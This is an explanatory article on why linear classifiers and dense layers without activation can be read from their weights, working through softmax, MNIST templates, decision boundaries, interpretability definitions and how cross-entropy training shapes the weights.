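# Why linear classifiers can be read from their weights, and why this stops working when classes are not linearly separable

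## What a linear classifier is and what it means to read one

A linear classifier scores each class by multiplying each number that describes an input by a learned weight and adding up the products. It then picks the class with the highest score. Spam filters, credit scores and medical risk scores have long worked this way. The idea goes back at least to the perceptron, a model that made yes-or-no decisions from a weighted sum, which Frank Rosenblatt simulated on an IBM computer in 1957.

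Linear classifiers are appealing partly because a person can work out from the trained weights how the model will treat any input. Large neural networks can't be read this directly, although they consist mostly of the same weighted sums, because engineers insert nonlinear functions between the sums. Engineers do this because some classes can't be divided by any flat boundary, and on those classes a linear classifier makes errors that no choice of weights can remove. The linear classifier is still just as readable when it makes these errors, and the model becomes hard to read only when someone adds a nonlinear layer to fix them.

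### From features to scores

A feature is one number describing an input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the number of times a word appears in an email. A label is the correct class of an example, which people usually supply in advance. The classifier has one weight for each pair of feature and class, plus one constant per class, called the bias, which it adds regardless of the input.

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, work through an image of only four pixels, with brightness values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the cat bias is 1.1. The cat score is therefore

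0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

Dog and ship each have their own four weights and bias. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score is 60.75, so the classifier predicts "dog". The ship score printed on the slide, 61.95, omits the ship's bias of −1.2.

Stacking the three rows of weights gives a table, or matrix, *W*, with one row per class and one column per feature. If *x* is the list of features, *b* the list of biases and *z* the list of scores, the whole computation is

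*z* = *Wx* + *b*.

Engineers call this a dense layer because every output depends on every input. *Dense layer*, a reference page for the software library Keras, defines the operation as `output = activation(dot(input, kernel) + bias)`. The kernel is the table of weights, and `dot` multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds the results. The layer then applies the activation function to each score before passing it on. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones as they are. If the programmer doesn't name an activation function, Keras applies none, and the layer outputs the scores unchanged.

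Because a linear classifier has no activation function, raising the second pixel of the four-pixel image by 1 always lowers the cat score by 0.5, whatever the values of that pixel and the other three. If a ReLU followed the sum, the same change would have no effect on the output for this image, because the cat score is already far below zero and the ReLU outputs 0 either way. For an image whose cat score is well above zero, the change would still lower the output by 0.5. Predicting the effect would therefore require knowing the pixel values as well as the weight.

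The raw scores, called logits, can be negative or very large, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is *e*^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable. With two classes, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, which is where the word "logit" comes from.

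Softmax is nonlinear, and programmers often specify it as the last layer's activation function, so describing a classifier as "without activation" can be confusing. Softmax does not change which class the classifier chooses, because it preserves the order of the logits and the class with the largest logit also gets the highest probability. Anyone who needs only the class can therefore skip it. Training needs the probabilities because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is large when the correct class has a low probability.

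### MNIST

MNIST is a standard dataset for trying such a classifier. Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled this collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits in the 1990s. It is small and old by current standards, but Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, still calls it a fundamental benchmark. Its ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. The model learns from 60,000 training images, and the other 10,000 are kept out of training and used for testing. The training classes are roughly equal in size, from 5,421 fives to 6,742 ones.

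Each MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 features. A linear classifier for the ten digits therefore has 7,840 weights and 10 biases. Dive into Deep Learning gives the same count for a clothing dataset in the same format. Each digit was scaled to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then shifted so that its centre of mass lay in the middle of the image. Each feature is a fixed position on the grid, so the weight for the pixel in row 14, column 14 would mean very little if some digits sat in the middle and others in a corner.

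In early tests, a linear classifier on the raw pixels got about 12 percent of the test images wrong. The best published result that Hajnal cites is an error rate of 0.09 percent, from a combination of several convolutional networks (neural networks designed for images).

### What "transparent" can mean

Whether 7,850 numbers count as readable depends on what one wants to learn from them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers call models interpretable without defining the word. The paper distinguishes transparency, which is some understanding of how the model works, from explanations made after the fact, such as a verbal justification or a picture. It divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

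A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. This is easy for a linear model with five features. It is much harder for the MNIST classifier, which requires 7,840 multiplications. At ten seconds each, these would take almost 22 hours, or less if the person skips blank pixels. Holding the whole model in mind is harder still. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) cites the psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, as one reason to build linear models with few terms.

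The MNIST classifier does better on decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Each feature is the brightness of a known spot, and each weight is how much brightness there counts for or against a digit. But Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too far, because weights can change with the choice of features. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

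Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, Lipton writes, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. This is slightly too strong for a softmax classifier. Adding the same amount to one pixel's weight in all ten classes changes no probability, so many sets of weights do equally well, and if flat boundaries can divide the training classes without error, the loss has no minimum. But the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than another, which is not guaranteed for deep networks.

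Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but with enough features they stop being simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through. They also stop being decomposable when their features are heavily engineered, because a single engineered feature may not mean much. Lipton thinks this engineering is often necessary, since a linear model usually needs it to be about as accurate as a deep network working on raw or lightly processed data. Deep networks also learn internal representations that people can visualise or cluster, which helps with after-the-fact explanation.

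This argument is strong when the models being compared are similarly accurate. It is weaker against a linear classifier on raw MNIST pixels, which keeps its meaningful inputs but is less accurate as a result. Probably the most useful property of a linear model is that it relates inputs to outputs in the same way everywhere, so one reading of the MNIST weights applies to all 70,000 images. The three senses don't cover this property, and Lipton mentions it only in passing, in a discussion of saliency maps. A saliency map marks the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, and it may look very different after a change to a single pixel of the input.

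Researchers still sort models by Lipton's scheme, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does for decision trees and other simple models. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) turns the scheme's senses into nested levels, so that a simulatable model is by definition also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting fits linear models badly. If a linear model's features are four anonymous columns from a bank's database, anyone can compute its output by hand, but the nested scheme would not count it as simulatable because nobody can explain its inputs.

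### Facts about the model and facts about the data

Reading a weight involves two steps that are easy to confuse. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) calls them evidence, which is objective information from the model, such as its parameters, and interpretation, which is the meaning people attach to that information. Suppose a pixel in the middle of the image has a large negative weight for the digit 0. The arithmetic guarantees the interpretation that ink there lowers the score for 0. The weight is also a clue that zeros are usually empty in the middle. This is true, but it is a claim about handwriting, so checking it requires looking at zeros.

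In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use linear models to show how far claims about a model can diverge from claims about the data. They study Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a model's output among its features. In the version they call true to the model, a feature's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value, so a feature with a weight of zero gets none. The version they call true to the data also gives a feature credit for its correlation with features the model uses. In one test, they trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so it got no credit in the first version, but it got some in the second because it correlates with the model's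 inputs.

Which version is right depends on the question. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision, which is a question about the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, the two-class form of the softmax classifier, to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions, then followed each ranking to set up to ten features, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the ranking that was true to the model. This result is useful to the applicant even though it is almost a matter of arithmetic for a linear model, because that version's score for a feature is exactly the amount by which resetting the feature changes the output.

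A biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug doesn't care about any particular model. To create a case with a known right answer, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose training pushes many weights to exactly zero. This time the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes. A Lasso tends to give weight to only a few genes in a correlated group, even though the rest are informative too. An Elastic Net, a linear model with a different penalty on its weights, itself spread weight across correlated genes. A gene can therefore have a weight of zero in one linear model and a sizeable weight in another, even when both are trained on the same measurements.

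## How to read a dense layer without activation from its weights

Whatever a weight leaves open about genes or handwriting, it fixes how the model treats its inputs. A toy email classifier is enough to show this. Its features are the number of times that "offer", "meeting" and "mum" appear in a message. Its classes are promotion, work and personal, and it has these weights and biases:

| | offer | meeting | mum | bias |
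|---|---|---|---|---|
| promotion | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| work | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| personal | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

### Contributions

A message with two "offers", one "meeting" and no "mum" becomes the input (2, 1, 0). Multiplying a weight by its feature's value gives that feature's contribution to the logit. For this message the contributions are:

| | offer | meeting | mum | bias | logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
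| promotion | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| work | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| personal | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.725, 0.267 and 0.008, so the classifier files the message under promotion.

A logit is the bias plus one product per feature. No product involves a second feature, so the logit splits exactly into the bias and a separate contribution from each feature. The bias can also count as a contribution. *First Approaches for Image Classification*, a set of lecture notes adapted from a Stanford course, adds a feature that always equals 1, and the biases become that feature's weights.

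As with the four-pixel image, a weight is the amount one more unit of its feature adds to the logit, whatever the input, so another "offer" always adds 2 to the promotion logit. The effect on the probability varies. A third "offer" raises the probability of promotion from 0.725 to 0.952, and a fourth raises it only to 0.993. But each one multiplies the odds of promotion against work by *e*², or about 7.4.

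Adding up contributions makes the scores depend on the scale of the input. Johnson (2019), in *Linear Classifiers*, a University of Michigan lecture, points out that halving the brightness of every pixel halves every score, if one ignores the biases. Similarly, pasting the email's text in twice doubles all the word counts. The logits become 6, 4 and −3.5, and the probability of promotion rises to 0.88, although a human reader would learn nothing new from the second copy.

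### Why only differences between rows matter

The promotion row can be misleading if read by itself as a list of words that make a message look promotional, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same list of numbers to every row of weights changes all of a message's logits by the same amount *t*. This multiplies each exponential and their total by *e*^*t*, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same.

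Adding 1 to every weight in the table, for example, gives the rows (3, 0, 1), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3). No weight is negative now, so "meeting" no longer seems to count against promotion. The message's logits become 6, 5 and 1.5, each 3 higher than before, but its probabilities stay the same.

A word can change the probability of a class even when its weight for that class is zero. "Mum" has a weight of 0 for promotion, but adding one "mum" to the message raises the probability of promotion from 0.725 to 0.821, because it lowers the work logit. A second "mum" cuts the probability to 0.604, because it raises the personal logit almost to the level of the promotion logit.

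The safe way to read the table is to subtract one row from another. Promotion minus work is (2, −3, 1), so each "offer" moves the gap between their logits by 2 towards promotion, each "meeting" by 3 towards work, and each "mum" by 1 towards promotion. Adding the same vector to every row leaves these differences unchanged. Ten classes have 45 such pairs, so a common compromise is to subtract the average row from every row, which makes each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes. "Mum" then has a weight of −1/3 for promotion, which is its effect on the promotion logit relative to the average logit.

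### Boundaries and distances

The boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which their logits are equal. Let *d* be the difference between their rows and *c* the difference between their biases. The gap between the logits is *g* = *d*·*x* + *c*, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the boundary is where *g* = 0. For promotion and work it is

2 × offer − 3 × meeting + mum = 0.

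The classifier therefore ranks promotion above work whenever twice the number of "offers" plus the number of "mums" exceeds three times the number of "meetings". This boundary is a plane in the three-dimensional space of word counts. Changing *d* tilts the plane, and changing *c* shifts it without tilting it. An empty message's logits are just the biases, 0, 0 and 0.5, so the classifier labels it personal, with a probability of only 0.45.

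Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, read trained weights as rules of this kind. They combined a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, with a linear layer that receives only the number of nodes of each colour. One task was to predict whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. The trained layer had equal and opposite weights for red and blue and a bias near zero, which reduces the inequality to "red ≥ blue". In another task, positive graphs contained a cycle and at least two red nodes. One training run gave red nodes a weight of 0.89 and the layer a bias of −1.3, so the score turns positive above 1.3 / 0.89 ≈ 1.46 red nodes, which in whole nodes means at least two.

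Azzolin and colleagues got such a short rule by dropping the weight for uncoloured nodes, which was about −0.001. This is safe only when there are few enough uncoloured nodes. The training graphs had at most 80 nodes, so uncoloured nodes could lower the score by less than 0.1. The largest test graphs had 250 nodes, which could lower it by about 0.25. Two red nodes leave a surplus of 0.48, so the rule still holds for these graphs, but it would fail on graphs with many hundreds of uncoloured nodes.

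The distance from an input to a boundary also follows from the weights. Moving the input by *s* changes the gap by *d*·*s*. For a step of a given length, this change is largest when *s* points along *d* or directly against it, and its size is then ‖*s*‖‖*d*‖, the product of the two lengths. The shortest step that closes a gap of *g* therefore has length |*g*| / ‖*d*‖.

For the message (2, 1, 0), the gap between promotion and work is 1 and the length of *d* is √(4 + 9 + 1), or about 3.74, so the boundary with work is 0.27 away. The boundary with personal is 1.20 away. The nearest point on the work boundary is roughly (1.86, 1.21, −0.07), which can't be a real email because word counts are whole numbers and can't be negative. Adding one more "meeting" to the message would change the answer to work.

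A case's distance from the boundary can help to decide when a classifier should give no answer. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) studied two-class linear classifiers that withhold their answer when the score is too close to the boundary. On medical data about the vertebral column, errors clustered near the boundary, so withholding answers there raised test accuracy from 76 to 90 percent on the remaining cases, but it left 48 percent of cases unanswered.

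### Units and zero points

A weight is the effect of one unit of its feature, so its size depends on the unit. In the four-pixel image from the Stanford slides, the second pixel had a brightness of 231 on a scale from 0 to 255 and a cat weight of −0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same classifier would have a weight of −127.5 for that pixel, but the pixel's contribution would still be −115.5. The sizes of two weights are therefore comparable only if their features share a scale, as pixels do but age and income don't. One remedy is to multiply each weight by the range or standard deviation of its feature before comparing.

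A feature's contribution doesn't depend on the unit it is measured in, but it does depend on where its zero lies. *First Approaches for Image Classification* recommends subtracting the average image from every image before training. An existing classifier can keep its weights and produce the same logits on the shifted images if the average image's total contribution to each class is added to that class's bias. However, this changes how much of each logit comes from the features and how much from the bias. If the average message contained one "offer", the two "offers" in the example would contribute 2 to promotion instead of 4, and the other 2 would be part of the bias.

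This matters for MNIST, where a blank pixel has the value 0. On raw pixels, the blank middle of a handwritten zero contributes nothing, even if the weights there are strongly negative for the digit 0. After the average image is subtracted, it contributes a positive amount, because its pixel values are below average and the weights are negative. The second version is more useful for explaining why an image scored higher than a typical one.

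### Templates

The 7,840 weights of an MNIST classifier are hard to read as a table, but each digit's row contains 784 weights, one for each pixel. Arranging them in a 28 by 28 grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones, produces a picture called a template. The template for 0 typically has a negative patch in the middle and a ring of positive weights around it. To compute the logit for a digit, the classifier multiplies each weight in that digit's template by the value of the pixel at the same position, then adds up the products and the bias.

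*First Approaches for Image Classification* likens this to finding the nearest of ten stored images, one per class. The two are equivalent if each class has a bias of −‖*w*‖²/2, where *w* is its template. The squared distance between an image *x* and a template *w* is ‖*x*‖² − 2*w*·*x* + ‖*w*‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest template is the one with the highest *w*·*x* − ‖*w*‖²/2, which is the linear classifier's score for that class.

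The average image of each digit is an obvious candidate for its template. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that comparing test images with these averages classifies 82 percent of them correctly. A softmax classifier trained on the same pixels gets about 90 percent right, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Trained templates still tend to resemble class averages because of the cross-entropy loss, but they have to emphasize what distinguishes each digit from the others.

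Having only one template per class severely limits the classifier when a class comes in several forms. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including ships, cars and horses. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 features. The ship template learned from these photographs is largely blue, as expected from pictures taken at sea. The horse template seems to show a horse with two heads, one at each end.

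The horse row shows two heads because some horses in the photographs face left and others face right. The row has to give both kinds a high score, but a weighted sum can't express "a head on the left or a head on the right". It can only add to the score for a head in each place separately, so a picture of a two-headed horse would get credit for both heads and could score higher than any real horse.

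The car template came out red, which *First Approaches for Image Classification* takes as a hint that CIFAR-10 has more red cars than cars of any other colour. That may be right, but the template is weak evidence for it. Only differences between rows affect the prediction, so the template could also be red because the other nine classes contain little red. Counting the cars of each colour in the dataset would settle the question.

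Pictures of weights are also useful for the first layer of a deeper network, because that layer multiplies the raw inputs in the same way. Goworek and colleagues gave the raw weights of four small game-playing networks to two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both named the right game in all 12 trials. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, the answers fell to chance, so the information was in the positions of the weights. Much of it was in the first layer, where a person can use a simple heatmap to see where each kind of object appears on the board. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what.

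### The worst small change

The distance to a boundary measures a step by its straight-line length. Work on images often uses a different limit, in which each pixel may change by at most a small amount *ε*. The change that raises a score most is then easy to find. It raises every pixel with a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by *ε*. Each pixel adds *ε* times the absolute value of its weight, so the score rises by

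*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

No other change within the limit can do better, because no pixel can add more than this. The same rule, applied to the difference between two classes' rows, gives the change that most favours one class over the other. For work and promotion, the absolute differences are 2, 3 and 1, which sum to 6. Moving each word count by a sixth in the unfavourable direction therefore closes the gap of 1 in the example message.

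Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this effect to explain why classifiers fail on images that look unchanged to people. If each of *n* inputs changes by at most *ε*, and the weights have an average absolute value of *m*, the score can move by up to *εmn*. Suppose the weights for two digits differ by 0.1 at each of 784 pixels, and each pixel may change by a tenth of the brightness range. The gap between the two scores can then move by 7.84, which changes the odds between the digits by a factor of about 2,500. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the gap by only about 0.28.

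For real images, the formula gives an upper limit, because a blank pixel can't go below zero. The exact worst case is still easy to compute by counting only the change each pixel's range allows.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) shows the worst change for a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens. It is recognisably the template with every weight reduced to its sign. The image has a noisy border, roughly three to five pixels wide, where the weights are close to zero but not exactly zero, so these pixels change by the full *ε* but barely affect the score. The sign pattern changes the score the most under a per-pixel limit, but a step proportional to the weights changes it more for the same straight-line length, which is the basis of the distance formula.

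### When a large weight does not decide the case

Rocha Filho and colleagues argue that the common practice of judging features' importance by the size of their weights can be wrong for a particular input, even when all the features have the same range. Their example is a linear support vector classifier, which is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. It has two features between 0 and 1, weights of −0.8 and 2, and a bias of 0.05, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero.

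The input (0.0526, 0.3) has a score of 0.608, so the prediction is positive. If the first feature keeps its value, the second can take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the prediction, because even at 0 the score is 0.008. If the second feature keeps its value and the first rises to 1, the score falls to −0.15 and the prediction flips. Fixing the first feature is therefore enough to guarantee the class, even though it has the smaller weight, while fixing the second is not.

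The contributions give a different impression. The second feature contributes 0.6 and the first contributes −0.042, so the second supplies almost all of the positive score. Both findings can hold because contributions describe how the features produced the score, while Rocha Filho and colleagues ask which values guarantee the result.

That question can also be answered from the weights, given the range of each feature. The calculation is the same as for the worst small change, but with a feature's whole range in place of *ε*. The second feature can lower the score by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is less than the score of 0.608. The first can lower it by 0.8 × 0.9474 ≈ 0.758, which is more than the score. A set of features guarantees the prediction exactly when the largest possible drops from all the other features add up to less than the score.

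The same arithmetic shows that this example is unusual. The first feature guarantees a positive prediction only when it is below 0.0625, whereas the second, which has the larger weight, does so whenever it is above 0.375. If both features took all values equally often, the second would guarantee a positive prediction ten times as often. Its weight is therefore a good guide to its overall importance, though not to its importance for this input.

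Similar cases occur in real data. Rocha Filho and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish one iris species from two others using four flower measurements, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. To explain a prediction, their algorithm drops each feature whose value isn't needed to guarantee that prediction. For one flower, it kept the first feature, with a weight of 0.87, and dropped the second, with a weight of −1.42. The second feature was already close to 0, so lowering it further could raise the score by only 0.08, far too little to bring it from −0.54 to zero. Changing the first feature could raise the score by 0.82, enough to reach zero.

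Their example from the vertebral column data is less convincing. The classifier withheld its answer, and the explanation kept a feature with a weight of −0.32 while dropping one with a weight of 0.86. Either feature can vary freely without moving the score out of the range where the classifier withholds its answer, but varying both can move it out. If the algorithm had tried them in the opposite order, it would have kept the feature with the weight of 0.86 instead, and the explanation would have been just as minimal.

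### Stacked layers without activations

Deep networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next. If none of the layers has an activation function, the whole stack is still a linear classifier. Let the first layer compute *h* = *Ax* + *a* and the second compute *z* = *Bh* + *b*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*z* = *B*(*Ax* + *a*) + *b* = (*BA*)*x* + (*Ba* + *b*).

*BA* is a single matrix and *Ba* + *b* is a single list of biases, so one dense layer computes the same logits. Each further layer merges into this one in the same way.

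We can rebuild the email classifier as such a stack. The first layer has two outputs, 3 × offer − meeting − 2 × mum and offer + 2 × meeting − 3 × mum. The second layer uses the first output as the promotion logit and the second as the work logit, and sets the personal logit to 0.5. Multiplying the two matrices gives the rows (3, −1, −2), (1, 2, −3) and (0, 0, 0). This is the original table with the personal row subtracted from every row, so all the probabilities stay the same.

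The extra layer can make a model much bigger without making it more capable. A stack that maps MNIST's 784 pixels to 100 intermediate outputs and then to ten logits has 79,510 weights and biases, but a single layer with 7,850 can do everything it does. If the middle layer is too narrow, the stack can do less than a single layer. For instance, the email classifier needs at least two intermediate outputs to represent the two independent differences between its rows.

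The way to read such a stack is to multiply its matrices first. Doubling all the weights and biases in the first layer and halving the weights in the second leaves every logit unchanged, and there are countless other ways to split the same product into two factors. The numbers in either layer alone are therefore partly arbitrary, but the product has a definite meaning. This method doesn't work with a ReLU between the layers, because which entries of *h* the ReLU sets to zero depends on the input.

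## How cross-entropy training sets the weights

The weights in the toy email classifier are made up, but a real classifier gets its weights from training, which starts from arbitrary values and changes them step by step to lower the loss on labelled examples. In a linear classifier, each step adds a multiple of a training input to each row of weights, so each finished row is its starting values plus a sum of multiples of the training inputs.

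### The loss and its gradient

Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In an example from Li and colleagues, the correct class gets a probability of 0.13, so the loss is 2.04. An untrained classifier for the ten digits gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about log 10, or 2.3. A classifier with a higher loss does worse than one that gives every digit the same probability.

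Suppose the example message, with two "offers" and one "meeting", was really about work. The classifier gave work a probability of 0.267, so the loss is −log 0.267 = 1.321.

To lower the loss, training needs to know how it changes with each weight, and the easiest place to start is the logits. The probability of the correct class *c* is *e*^*z*_*c* divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking minus the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction:

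*L* = log(*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … + *e*^*z*ₙ) − *z*_*c*.

A tiny increase in the logit *z*_*k* raises the first term at the rate *e*^*z*_*k* divided by the sum, which is *p*_*k*, the probability that softmax gives to class *k*. The second term lowers the loss at a rate of 1, but only if *k* is the correct class. With a label *y*_*k* of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the derivative is

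∂*L*/∂*z*_*k* = *p*_*k* − *y*_*k*.

For the message, these errors are 0.725 for promotion, −0.733 for work and 0.008 for personal. The errors of an example always sum to zero, because its probabilities and its labels each sum to 1.

A weight affects the loss only through the logit of its own class, and raising it by 1 raises that logit by the value of its feature. The derivative for the weight that connects feature *i* to class *k* is therefore

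∂*L*/∂*w*_*ki* = (*p*_*k* − *y*_*k*) × *x*_*i*,

or, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) puts it, prediction minus label, multiplied by the input feature. For the bias, whose feature is always 1, the derivative is just the error.

Actor, Gruber and Cyr (2025) prove in *Deriving Transformer Architectures from Implicit Multinomial Regression* that the same error, *p* − *y*, appears at the logits of any differentiable model trained with cross-entropy, including deep networks. A linear classifier only has to multiply this error by the raw features to get the gradient for its weights, whereas a deep network has to backpropagate it through all its layers.

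### One step on one message

Gradient descent multiplies each derivative by a small number, the learning rate *η*, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the message gives these weights:

| | offer | meeting | mum | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promotion | 1.855 | −1.073 | 0 | −0.073 |
| work | 0.147 | 2.073 | −1 | 0.073 |
| personal | −1.002 | −0.001 | 2 | 0.499 |

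The message's logits are now 2.565, 2.440 and −1.505. The probability of work has risen from 0.267 to 0.465, and the loss has fallen to 0.767. A second step on the same message would raise the probability to 0.620 and change the predicted class to work.

The weights for "mum" stayed the same because the message doesn't contain the word. The weights for "offer" changed twice as much as those for "meeting" because "offer" appears twice. The size of the change depends only on the counts and the errors, even though a person would probably say that "meeting" is the word that marks this message as work.

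The change in the logits follows a simple rule. The step adds *η*(*y*_*k* − *p*_*k*)*x* to row *k* and *η*(*y*_*k* − *p*_*k*) to its bias. Multiplying the new row by the same input *x* shows that the logit changes by

*η* × (‖*x*‖² + 1) × (*y*_*k* − *p*_*k*),

where ‖*x*‖² is the sum of the squared features. For the message this sum is 4 + 1 = 5, so each logit moves by 0.6 times (*y*_*k* − *p*_*k*). The personal logit falls by 0.005, yet the probability of personal rises slightly, from 0.008 to 0.009, because the promotion logit falls much further.

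The squared length makes training sensitive to the scale of the inputs. Pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 give a squared length 65,025 times as large as the same pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so a learning rate that suits one scale won't suit the other. Calvin University's course notebook *MNIST with PyTorch* divides every pixel by 255 before training.

A training step on one message also changes the logits of other messages. By the same calculation, the logit of class *k* for another message *q* changes by *η*(*x*·*q* + 1)(*y*_*k* − *p*_*k*), so the effect depends on how many words the two messages share. For a message consisting of a single "offer", the probability of promotion falls from 0.821 to 0.763. A message with only "mums" shares no words with the training message, so its logits change only through the biases.

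### Rows as sums of training inputs

Each further step adds another multiple of an input to each row. After *T* steps, as Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) show in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, the table of weights is its initial value plus the sum of all these additions. For one class, this means

row *k* = initial row *k* + Σ *η*(*y*_*k* − *p*_*k*)*x*,

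where the sum runs over every example at every step, with the probabilities as they stood at that step. In practice, engineers usually average the gradient over a batch of examples before each step, which divides each term by the batch size but leaves the form of the sum alone. Optimizers such as Adam do change it, because they rescale the step for each weight separately.

If training starts from zero, each row is therefore a sum of training inputs weighted by errors. An image of a 3 is added to the row for 3 and subtracted from the other nine. An image that the classifier already labels correctly with near certainty adds almost nothing. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes a similar contrast between two ways to store an item in a table of weights. Plain addition writes the full item every time, while the "delta rule" writes only the difference between the target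 and what the table already returns. Under plain addition, the row for 3 would be the sum of all the images of a 3.

The errors sum to zero across the classes, so the changes to a feature's weights do too. If the weights start at zero, the classifier's rows therefore stay centred throughout training, and subtracting the average row from every row would not change them.

Multiplying the sum by a new input *q* gives another way to compute a logit. Each training example contributes its error times *x*·*q*, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this form to 1964 work on the perceptron. They point out that it could show which training examples a prediction draws on, and that no example is forgotten, because every one stays in the sum. But this form requires much more storage. Ten passes through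 MNIST produce 600,000 pairs of an image and its errors, with 794 numbers in each pair. That is about 476 million numbers, compared with 7,850 for the weights and biases.

The weights alone aren't enough to recover the individual images. Each row has only 784 weights, but 60,000 images could have contributed to it, so many different combinations of images would add up to the same row. Tracing a prediction back to its training images requires a record of the errors.

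The same identity holds for any linear layer inside a deep network trained by gradient descent. According to *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), such layers effectively memorize the error patterns from their training. But a hidden layer's errors are derivatives passed back through the later layers, and don't correspond to named classes. Beyond the first hidden layer, the inputs are also outputs of other units, which change during training. In a linear classifier, both parts of the sum have a clear meaning because the inputs are images and the errors are differences between labels and probabilities.

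The sum reduces to a table of weights only because it measures overlap with a dot product. Schlegel and colleagues built layers that use nonlinear measures of similarity instead. These layers can't be reduced to a table of fixed size, and each training example adds a new pair to the model.

### Why MNIST templates look like digits

The first step on MNIST can be worked out by hand. If all weights start at zero, every digit has a probability of 0.1 for every image. The value of *y* − *p* is then 0.9 for an image's correct digit and −0.1 for each of the others. Averaging over the whole training set, and treating the ten classes as equally large, gives

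row *k* = (*η*/10) × (average image of digit *k* − average of all images).

This single step gives the template for 0 negative weights in the middle and positive weights along the ring, because the average 0 has much less ink in the middle and more along the ring than the average of all digits.

The digit 1 is the most common in the training data and 5 is the rarest, so the average 1 counts slightly more in the row of weights for 1 than the average 5 does in the row for 5. The first training step also gives the 1 class a small positive bias and the 5 class a small negative bias.

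At this point the classifier is close to one that assigns each image to the nearest of the ten class averages, but it still lacks the biases needed to do that. Subtracting the overall average doesn't change which class scores highest, because the same average is subtracted in every row.

Later steps change the templates mainly where digits are easy to confuse. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.7 to 9 for an image of a 4, the next step subtracts much of this image from the row for 9 and adds it to the row for 4. An equally ambiguous 9 has the opposite effect. The two changes cancel where both images have ink and leave weight where only one does, such as at the stroke that closes the top of the 9. These changes move the templates away from the class averages, but the templates still look more like digits than the first-layer weights of a network with a hidden layer do. Calvin University's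 notebook suggests that students remove the hidden layer and retrain to see this.

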